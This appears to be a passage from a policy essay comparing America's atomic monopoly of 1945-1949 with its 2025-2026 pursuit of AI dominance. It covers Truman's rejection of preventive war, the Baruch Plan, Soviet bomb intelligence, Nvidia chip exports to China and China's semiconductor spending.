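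American planners doubted that atomic bombs could win a war. In May 1949 a committee reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the likely effects of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, writes that the committee expected the attacks to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but not to break the population's will, and thought they might even strengthen it. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes the war plan that the Chiefs approved that December. The planners assumed that Soviet armies would overrun Western Europe, and that the Americans and British would hold Britain and North Africa and then fight their way back, much as they had in 1944.

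The United States therefore had a monopoly on the bomb but not unbalanced power in Waltz's sense, because the Soviet army could probably take Paris even though it could not reach America. Waltz expected capricious policy from a state that faced no serious threat. American leaders in 1948 thought they faced a very serious one, so their behaviour is only a partial test of his argument.

### What the United States did with the bomb

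Truman believed the bomb would help him in his dealings with Stalin, though Holloway thinks this mattered less to him than forcing Japan to surrender. The bomb helped very little with Stalin. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped the Soviets would be more accommodating, but they were more stubborn. Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb to pressure him and thought any sign of weakness would invite more pressure, so he adopted a line he called "tenacity and steadfastness". Washington never worked out how to use the bomb to win Soviet concessions.

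Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. He came closest in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe. Holloway points out that nobody had modified these planes to carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, but by then an airlift had been supplying the city for almost a year, so it is hard to say how much the bombers contributed. The monopoly did not stop Communists from taking full control of Czechoslovakia in 1948.

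Later research suggests that this is the usual pattern. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons deter attacks well but seldom make another state give something up. A threat to destroy cities over an ordinary dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would harm the attacker far more than winning the dispute would help.

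The bomb did affect policy in less obvious ways. Holloway thinks it made Stalin both more cautious about war and less willing to compromise. The bomb also gave Americans the confidence to commit themselves to defending Western Europe, which they did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. This was a large expansion of American aims, but the Europeans wanted it, and the Soviet threat is enough to explain it.

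The best evidence of capricious conduct is the American treatment of Britain. Britain had set aside its own bomb project in 1943 to join the American one as a junior partner, and in September 1944 Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both sides ended it. Most of Congress knew nothing of this agreement when it passed the McMahon Act in 1946, which barred the government from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist had hardened attitudes, but Congress mainly argued about whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home. The British decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, and they tested it in October 1952. A change of president, official secrecy and a domestic dispute had undone a promise to a close partner, much as Waltz would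 have predicted. But the damage was limited because Britain still needed American protection and the United States still needed Britain.

### Why Truman refused preventive war

Gentile shows that some American officers and officials wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official study of the air war in the Pacific, argued in 1947 that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force meant to destroy you, so attacking that force first is self-defence. In a classified memo of April 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie recommended a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons.

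In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini reported that taking the offensive was the only generally effective defence against atomic attack. The board, chaired by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted the armed forces ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs bracketed these paragraphs and sent them to the White House without arguing against the change, noting that the decision belonged to the US president.

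Truman rejected preventive war, writing in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile gives two reasons why it never became official policy. Many Americans believed that their country should never strike first, and nobody could define what would justify doing so. It was unclear, for example, whether it was enough that Soviet leaders predicted the defeat of capitalism or that they had built a bomb. When Anderson recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, the Air Force's chief of staff removed him as head of the Air War College.

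Historians disagree about how serious the danger of preventive war was. The strategist Bernard Brodie, who lived through the debate, remembered its advocates as a very small but earnest minority. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, which publishes roundtables on historical scholarship, the historian Marc Trachtenberg holds that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars think. Gentile's account partly supports Trachtenberg, since the people who raised the idea included admirals, generals and a cabinet member.

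Supporters of a democratic lead in AI can fairly cite Truman's refusal and Anderson's dismissal as cases in which civilian control worked. But Truman turned down a war that his own military experts did not expect to win quickly. His refusal is weaker evidence of what a president would do with a weapon that would let the United States disarm a rival with little loss to itself, which is what Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be.

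The timing is also worrying, because a leading state may be most tempted to attack when it sees its lead disappearing. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began in June 1950. That August, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for willingness to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and Anderson's interview came shortly afterwards.

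### How far the monopoly drove the Soviet programme

Soviet leaders knew about the bomb for years before they took it seriously. According to a review of Holloway's book in the New York Review of Books, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear physics, guessed there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Soviet spies had also obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. But the Soviet effort stayed small, partly because Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief, suspected the reports were a trick to make his country waste money.

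On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that set up a special committee under Beria and turned the Soviet atomic project into a crash programme. He told its scientific director to ask for whatever he liked. In 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on it, in a country devastated by war. The effort was expensive and followed directly from what the Americans had done, as the alarm objection predicts.

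It is harder to say whether a different American policy would have prevented it, though Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought it might. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, he warned that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would drive the Soviets to an all-out effort to build their own. He suggested that the United States offer to stop making bombs and lock away those it had, if the Soviet Union and Britain would also stop and all three agreed never to use one without the others' consent. Stimson had earlier wondered whether Russia should become freer before America shared anything. By September he thought that demanding internal change would cause enough resentment to make it less likely. Amodei's 2024 essay revived the hope Stimson had given up, of using a technological lead to liberalize a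 rival.

Stalin had signed his decree three weeks before Stimson wrote. Holloway, quoted by Carnegie Corporation, thinks Stalin would still have wanted a bomb if the Americans had told him about theirs before using it. Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger and a Soviet bomb as the obvious remedy. Even if Truman had never tried to gain anything from the bomb, Stalin would have counted it in the balance of power. This is very close to Waltz's point about moderation, and it weakens the hope that a leader could avoid alarming its rivals by behaving well.

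The Americans tried to give up the monopoly on their own terms. In early 1946 a group of experts that included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, proposed an international authority to run all dangerous atomic work. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations. The authority would own or manage the dangerous stages from uranium mining onwards, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first. In December the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

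The dispute over the order of steps came from the American monopoly. In *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Oppenheimer (1946) treats knowledge as part of that monopoly and warns that even theoretical information would shorten a rival's work. The Americans therefore wanted to release it gradually. Meanwhile, they would at least go on making the explosive material for bombs, as Bush and Groves had assumed in November 1945 in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*. To Moscow, the plan meant opening the country to inspectors and stopping Soviet work while only the Americans knew how to build the weapon, knowledge they would still have after dismantling their last one. Aschenbrenner's offer to China has the same weakness, since the weaker side has to give up its means of resistance first.

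A fairer sequence of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan, given how much Stalin wanted a bomb. Still, Rendall and colleagues note that recent proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modeled on it, face some of the same obstacles.

### How the monopoly ended

American intelligence expected the monopoly to last much longer than it did. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, reports that in October 1946 analysts predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 most likely, and they repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Burr (2009) found that they issued it again three weeks after the test, when air samples had already revealed radioactive debris. Stimson, with much less information, had guessed that a Soviet bomb would take between four and twenty years, and the test came just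 short of four years after he wrote.

The analysts went wrong partly because they assumed that the measures meant to slow the Soviets down were working. The United States and Britain had bought control of high-grade uranium outside America, and there were strict limits on exports of equipment. In 1947 a source at a chemical plant in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Total American production was three to five tons a year, and the only plausible use for 30 tons a month was to make uranium metal. The analysts calculated that this implied a large programme, but decided from prewar surveys of Soviet ore that the programme could not be that large. In fact the Soviets were using poorer ore from the Urals. Governments that restrict exports of AI chips could make the same mistake, because cutting off a rival's supply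 gives them a reason to believe that the rival is stuck.

The analysts learned of real difficulties in the Soviet project. The CIA's July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress the previous summer. The first Soviet test came twenty months after the date the Soviet government had set in 1946, but that schedule was far more ambitious than the Americans imagined. Holloway estimates that espionage shortened the monopoly by two or three years, since the Soviet Union would otherwise not have had a bomb until 1951 or 1952.

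American superiority outlasted the monopoly. Burr reports that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951, when the United States had 438. But the Soviet atomic test alarmed Washington in turn. Truman ordered the development of the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and that April an official report, NSC 68, called for a huge military build-up. Stalin had kept the test secret partly to avoid provoking such a reaction, and he does not seem to have felt much safer afterwards.

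It is less certain whether the end of the monopoly encouraged Stalin to approve North Korea's invasion of the South. Burr says it emboldened him. Holloway gives more weight to the Communist victory in China, because the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for its third bomb until late December 1949, a month before Stalin let Kim Il Sung know he was willing to help. Holloway's explanation fits the small size of the Soviet stockpile better, though a successful test may give a leader confidence before he has an arsenal.

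The Soviet bomb showed that a frightened rival can catch up despite being poorer and starting late. The United States had not made a bid for dominance, so the bomb did not defeat such a bid, but it ended the chance to make one later.

### How far the case applies to AI

Stalin's alarm is the part of this history that best applies to AI. He was reacting to the American bomb and would have feared it under any president, and a Chinese government could reason the same way about superintelligence. Like Stalin, it might be slow to believe its own spies and then react very suddenly. Hiroshima gave Stalin undeniable proof of the bomb's power, but AI may produce no comparable event, or may produce one only when the leading country is already too far ahead to catch.

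American restraint in these years is weaker evidence about AI, because the United States had few bombs and the Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe. A state with a decisive lead in AI would face no such limits, and its lead would probably also be easier to use. Truman's threats were hard to believe because he could only threaten to kill enormous numbers of people, whereas a state far ahead in AI might break into a rival's networks, disable its weapons or squeeze its economy without killing many. Even if Sechser and Fuhrmann are right about why nuclear threats fail, those reasons may not apply to threats from a state with an AI monopoly.

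AI could spread to rivals faster or more slowly than the bomb did. Even with Fuchs's help, the Soviets needed mines, reactors and hundreds of thousands of workers, while a thief who copies a trained AI model needs only enough chips to run it. But owning a bomb did not help anyone design a better one, so American progress depended on factories and scientists, as Soviet progress did. If AI helps its owner build better AI, and a lead therefore compounds as Aschenbrenner expects, Stalin's success would be a poor guide to how quickly a rival could catch up.

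Advocates of an American lead can fairly say that when a democracy alone had a revolutionary weapon, its president overruled people who wanted to use it on the Soviet Union, and that the Soviet Union, though alarmed, did not go to war to end the monopoly. But the period does not show that the United States would behave well with unchecked power, because its power was checked in those years. Critics can fairly say that the monopoly frightened the Soviet Union more than good conduct could reassure it, and that Americans badly misjudged how long their lead would last. They have less support for claiming that American restraint would have kept the Soviet Union from building a bomb, since the historian who worked most closely with the Soviet evidence thinks Stalin would have wanted one anyway.

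## The US policy of AI dominance, 2025 to 2026

Donald Trump's administration has declared a policy of global dominance in AI, although the United States has no monopoly on the technology and China is a close competitor. The Truman administration, by contrast, had a monopoly on the bomb but no declared policy of using it to dominate the Soviet Union.

Officials use "dominance" loosely. A country leads in AI if its systems are the best now. It stays ahead if it keeps that position for years, perhaps by holding others back as well as working faster. It dominates, in the sense of decisive superiority, only if its lead would let it overrule every rival.

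### What officials say they want

In November 2024, shortly before Trump returned to office, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover". The comparison with the project that built the atomic bomb suggests that AGI would be a weapon as well as a prize. The commission considered the United States and China "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one critical technology to another, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

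The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with a statement by Trump that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". An unchallenged power is roughly what Waltz meant by an unbalanced one. But the measures that follow resemble a company's plan to dominate a market. The White House reasons that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. It therefore wants to cut regulation, build data centres and sell American chips, models and applications as a package to any country willing to join its alliance, while denying computing power to adversaries. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said at the launch that the world should continue to "run on American technology", in a statement reproduced by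 the law firm Katten. This is roughly the kind of dominance Microsoft had in office software, and it does not include the ability to disarm rivals.

Four months later, White House officials wrote in the *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) that the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself". They blamed earlier leaders for taking on endless global burdens, a criticism close to Waltz's warning about overextension. They want American AI and American standards to "drive the world forward", and they seek an advantage in military AI and enough "military overmatch" to deter a war over Taiwan. These aims are consistent with staying ahead. They also promise to stop any other nation from becoming dominant enough to threaten American interests, and a Chinese official could adopt the same principle.

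Two passages in the strategy go further. The first is the wish that "No adversary or danger should be able to hold America at risk". It ends a paragraph about resilient infrastructure, but officials separately ask for the Golden Dome, a missile shield for the American homeland. A state that nobody could hold at risk would not need to fear retaliation, which was Mearsheimer's condition for global hegemony. The sentence reads like an aspiration, but a Chinese or Russian planner whose security rests on being able to retaliate would probably take it seriously. The second passage concerns the Western Hemisphere, where officials want a preeminence that "allows us to assert ourselves confidently where and when we need to". Waltz used the same region to show how little restraint the United States exercised where nobody could check it.

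The wording closest to decisive superiority is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order to the armed forces and intelligence agencies in which Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". But most of its instructions are about buying commercial models faster, finding enough computing power and training staff. If carried out perfectly, they would help American forces use AI better than Chinese forces do. That could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan, but it would not remove China's nuclear weapons.

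Two months later, officials set a lower goal. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), released on 18 August according to Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), calls for "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space but only "competitive advantage" in military AI. Officials treat AGI as a possible source of new opportunities and threats, and they want to lead partly so that a breakthrough does not catch the country by surprise. They trust their own nuclear forces because an enemy would have to deal with submarines, land-based missiles and bombers at once: "No single breakthrough defeats all three." Sceptics such as Fearon make much the same argument against Aschenbrenner, and it would also apply to any rival with similarly varied forces.

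Trump's speeches are bolder than his officials' papers. On 19 November 2026 he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, chaired by Xi Jinping, that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence". Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Trump uses superintelligence, or SI, to mean AI in general, so he was not claiming to have the overwhelming system that Aschenbrenner describes. He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He does not reject all cooperation either. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that four days before the speech, the United States and nine partner countries had signed a declaration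 on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains.

The policy is to stay ahead, and officials describe it in the language of domination. They have not adopted the main steps of Aschenbrenner's plan, such as turning the labs into a guarded national project and offering China a settlement once it has lost. The closest provision in Trump's June order is an instruction to help willing companies protect their models from theft. But foreign governments have to guess at American intentions partly from what officials say, and a cautious rival can't assume that a president who promises a decisive and enduring advantage is referring only to procurement.

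### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead differ because they measure different things. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that China's best models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Epoch combines scores on many tests into one index and counts how long a Chinese model takes to match an American one. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it misses those that companies keep private, and it does not measure how well an army or an economy uses the models. The estimate is also old by the standards of this field.

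The gap is longer when measured by chips. When Washington decided in January 2026 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the chip was roughly 18 months behind the company's best, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). By November it was two generations behind. These figures compare the best American chips with the best that Chinese companies could lawfully import, so they leave out China's own chips and any that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

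A gap in chips need not produce an equal gap in models. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* (December 2025) argued that Chinese companies could already build models that rival the leading American ones, and had comparable talent and data. China also generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024. According to the paper, access to the best chips had been America's one true advantage. Brookings found that American spending is far higher, but spending is an input and does not show which country is ahead.

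The government does not seem to expect a long lead. The White House plan says officials should test American models for dangers such as help with weapons because those dangers preview what foreign adversaries will have "in the near future".

By these figures, America leads in models by months, well short of the two years Aschenbrenner wants for safety. He thinks a few months might be enough for decisive superiority if AI systems began improving themselves very quickly. Until that happens, China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, build most of what American companies build, and hurt the American economy. American power is therefore not unbalanced in Waltz's sense, so present American conduct cannot show how the country would behave if it were.

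It can still help test a smaller claim, that American policy follows domestic politics more than foreign threats. The chip trade is a useful case because Washington has changed its policy several times while the technology and the rival stayed much the same.

### Selling chips to China, April 2025 to November 2026

The United States began restricting advanced AI chips in 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker versions for Chinese customers, including the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration moved to stop those sales as well. In July it allowed them, provided that the government received 15 per cent of the revenue. The Action Plan, published the same month, called denying computing power to adversaries a matter of national security. China's internet regulator then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns.

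In May 2025, as Trump visited the Middle East, his administration also announced that it would scrap a Biden-era rule that limited chip sales to most of the world. It said the change would "maintain global AI dominance", according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. The Commerce Department promised a replacement, but none appeared for eighteen months. Meanwhile, Chinese companies rented American chips in other countries' data centres.

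In October 2025 Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to what Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) called a one-year deal to roll back some trade and technology controls. On 8 December Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more capable chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of sales going to the US government. The Atlantic Council noted that federal prosecutors in Houston had announced the same morning that they had broken up a ring smuggling H200s to China.

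The Commerce Department turned Trump's post into a rule in January 2026. Officials would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming denial, as before. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the rule required independent laboratories in the United States to test the chips and capped exports to China at half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use.

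According to a congressional report described in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), the department had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026. Some of the buyers, such as Alibaba and Tencent, were on a Pentagon list of companies with links to the Chinese military. Far fewer chips arrived. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing, and that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China.

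American policy then tightened again in one week of November. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the leading advocate of selling to China, had resigned after admitting to an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On Monday 16 November, the day Trump left for Shenzhen, the government issued a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explains that suppliers now need permission to sell to any data centre that rents Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences to buy. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, without giving a reason.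 On Friday the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sales of older chips needed no further limits.

### Caprice or ordinary politics

Each of these steps has an ordinary explanation, and some of the explanations are good.

Trade bargaining accounts for much of the loosening. The H200 decision came weeks after the October truce, and Trump said that Xi had responded positively. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, Trump also suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government that relaxes its controls because a rival can hurt it is responding to outside power, which is the opposite of what Waltz meant by caprice. Bargaining explains the November rule less well. Trump was then calling relations with China very good, and the Chinese foreign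 ministry complained that the rule broke an understanding between the two governments. However, The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes punitive steps on technology before meeting Chinese leaders, so the timing may have been a tactic.

Officials also argued on strategic grounds that banning American chips encouraged Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, whose chips were improving. They thought selling an older Nvidia chip might slow China's drive for independence, earn money for the American industry and still keep the best hardware out of reach. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes officials moving from denial to "managed access" for these reasons. On this view, officials reversed themselves partly because they were learning. Bessent's comments in November are consistent with this, since he defended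 both sales of older chips and the ban on renting new ones.

But the strategic argument does not explain why the government takes a share of the revenue. If a chip is too dangerous to sell, a payment of 15 or 25 per cent does not make it safer. The argument also does not explain why officials left the rental loophole open for eighteen months, since renting gave Chinese companies access to the newest chips without any of the dependence that managed access was supposed to create.

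Lobbying helps explain the decision to allow H200 sales to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* presents the decision as a sign of his close personal relationship with Trump. His influence had limits, since Trump never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips there.

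The scandal best explains the timing of the November rule. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in Joe Biden's White House, said the controversy around Huang had driven the rule. Doshi is a political opponent, but the dates support him. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access that a Republican congressman had introduced in 2025. The government waited ten months after that vote, then acted within about a week of Huang's fall. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, though it was the Commerce Department's responsibility, after Bessent had publicly criticized Commerce for moving too slowly against Megaspeed.

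This closely resembles Waltz's account of Bosnia. The danger abroad had been there all along, and Washington dealt with it only after an embarrassment at home. As in Bosnia, the resulting policy may well have been good, but neither Beijing nor the Malaysian owner of a data centre could have predicted it a month earlier from anything China had done.

Through every reversal, though, Washington refused to allow direct sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. The Biden administration had kept a similar limit, so the restriction survived a change of party as well as lobbying. Waltz would probably attribute this steadiness to the presence of a serious rival. Lobbying and trade diplomacy had more influence over less advanced chips, where American leaders thought less was at stake.

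The sales are also evidence about American aims. A government that believed a lead of a few months would decide a race for permanent supremacy would hardly approve the sale of nearly 900,000 powerful AI chips to its only serious competitor. Trump's officials either doubt that AI will bring decisive superiority or do not let the possibility guide their decisions. That should reassure China a little, but it is less reassuring about how carefully they would think if decisive superiority came within reach.

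### The accord and the "guardrail"

Trump has been much more consistent on regulation than on chip policy. He revoked Biden's main AI order when he took office, and his Action Plan proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. In mid-September 2026, after a summer of serious incidents involving AI agents, Axios reported that he had again rejected guardrails, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

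Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls at the companies, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

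The accord fits Trump's record since January 2025 and was probably not a sudden change of heart. Several of the companies had been asking for common rules, Trump did not want legislation, and a voluntary agreement let both sides claim success.

In his remark about a strong and smart president, Trump proposed to rely on the president's character, whereas the founders' checks were meant to work whatever that character was. He was talking about AI at home, and he may have been partly joking. But the president's character would matter even more to foreigners, who have few other protections against American power. Waltz expected other states to discount assurances like the promise that a good president will look after things, since they cannot choose the next one.

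The June order on national security also weakens one possible check, the power of engineers to stop uses of AI they object to. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or restrict its use. This is sensible in one respect, since no army wants a supplier that can switch off its equipment during a war. The order forbids unlawful surveillance and tells agencies to respect Americans' constitutional rights, but its civil liberties protections, like most of Amodei's proposals, concern American citizens.

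Congress has had some influence on the chip trade, mostly by making it public. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figures on approved chips, and senators have introduced bills that would let Congress review chip licences. Trump changed the policy on the H200 with a social media post, and the formal rule followed five weeks later without a vote in Congress. Advocates of a democratic lead can point out that a free press and an independent legislature helped make the matter public, which would be much less likely in China, but no law stopped the president from changing the policy.

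Washington has made small commitments to restrain itself abroad. In September it agreed to a dialogue with China on superintelligence. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, neither government included this understanding in a written statement. If Washington kept a commitment like that when it became inconvenient, that would count against the first objection, but so far nothing has tested it.

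### What a checked power's conduct can show

Domestic politics shaped the timing of American decisions on the chip trade even though a capable rival was only months behind. Critics of superiority can argue that the government would be even less disciplined without a rival, since it left a known loophole open for eighteen months while competing with China.

This supports Waltz's theory less than it seems to. He said that the absence of threat *permits* capricious policy, but here the policy was erratic while the threat was present. The McMahon Act, which broke Roosevelt's promise to Britain, also dates from a time of threat, since Washington was already worried about the Soviet Union in 1946. Perhaps American policy is unsteady because power changes hands often and agencies compete, and the Cold War looked steadier to Waltz in retrospect than it did to allies at the time. If so, decisive superiority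 would be dangerous less because it would change American behaviour than because everyone else would lose the ability to resist the way America already behaves.

One administration is also a small sample. Trump's personal style clearly matters, including his announcements on social media and his reliance on friendships with executives, and a different president might have managed the same rivalry more consistently. Waltz's claim is about a state's position, whoever leads it. A proper test would look at whether several presidents of different temperaments behave in similar ways. The change from Biden to Trump gives the claim little support, because within months of an election Washington dropped a licensing system that covered most of the world, and nothing China had done explains why.

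Defenders of American policy can also say that chips are the wrong test, because leaders treated them as trade goods. Governments are often careless about what they think is minor and more serious when survival is at stake. That may be true, and the steady ban on the best chips supports it. But decisive superiority would by definition leave very little that threatened American survival, so Washington would see most decisions about other countries as minor. Its policy towards countries that already cannot threaten the United States, including the June 2026 suspension of foreign access to American models, may therefore be a better guide to how it would then behave than its policy towards China.

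## China's response to American superiority

The chip restrictions that Trump's officials loosened and tightened date from October 2022, when the Biden administration limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had explained that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". No other American effort to get ahead in AI has lasted long enough for anyone to study China's reaction in detail.

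China has reacted in many ways, but it is hard to separate these reactions from what it would have done anyway. Its government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and money it would have spent regardless is industrial policy, not balancing. A Chinese measure supports the alarm objection if it changed after an American move, or if it required a sacrifice that China would make only out of fear of the United States.

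### Chips and state money

*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates China's most ambitious chip programme to 2014 and 2015. The government has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it. The target was for Chinese companies to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30 per cent. Huawei, the telecoms company that now designs China's leading AI chips, began replacing American technology in 2019, after the first Trump administration cut off its access, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. The programme therefore predates the 2022 export controls, although Huawei's part in it was a response to American pressure.

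For years officials pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and tools, but the companies mostly preferred the better foreign ones. Buying Chinese became a sensible precaution once the American export controls had shown that Washington could cut off supplies. CSIS reports that Chinese chipmaking equipment had only 10 to 15 per cent of the home market before the controls tightened. Between 2024 and 2025 its share rose from 25 to 35 per cent, above the government's target of 30. This looks like balancing, because years of subsidies had not produced the same result. Most of the new equipment probably makes older kinds of chip, though, and nobody has comprehensive data on how fast companies are switching.

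The state has also spent more. In 2024 it created the third instalment of a chip fund that began in 2014. The new instalment is 344 billion yuan, about as large as the first two together. In 2025 it created a fund of up to 1 trillion yuan for technology start-ups, according to Exame's *China prepara plano de R$ 1,53 trilhão para expandir data centers* (2026). The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 made AI a priority.

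The largest and least certain sum comes from a June 2026 Bloomberg report that officials were drafting a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres. State-owned telecoms companies would run most of the centres, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology. *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026) notes that the government had not confirmed the plan and that its details might change. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reported in September that work on such a network was accelerating.

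The reported plan averages about $59 billion a year. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* compares this with the roughly $725 billion that American technology companies plan to spend on AI in 2026. The comparison understates the Chinese effort because it leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and data centres cost less to build in China. Even so, a government that thought its survival depended on matching an American superintelligence would probably try to spend much more.

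Epoch AI has estimated what all the spending has produced so far. To compare different chips, it expresses each one's processing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that went on sale in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Processing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

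Huawei is on course to nearly double its output in a year but still produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. It has also relied on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives a lower figure for 2026, less than 1 per cent, but it counts only Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the output of all Huawei's American competitors.

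### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred it

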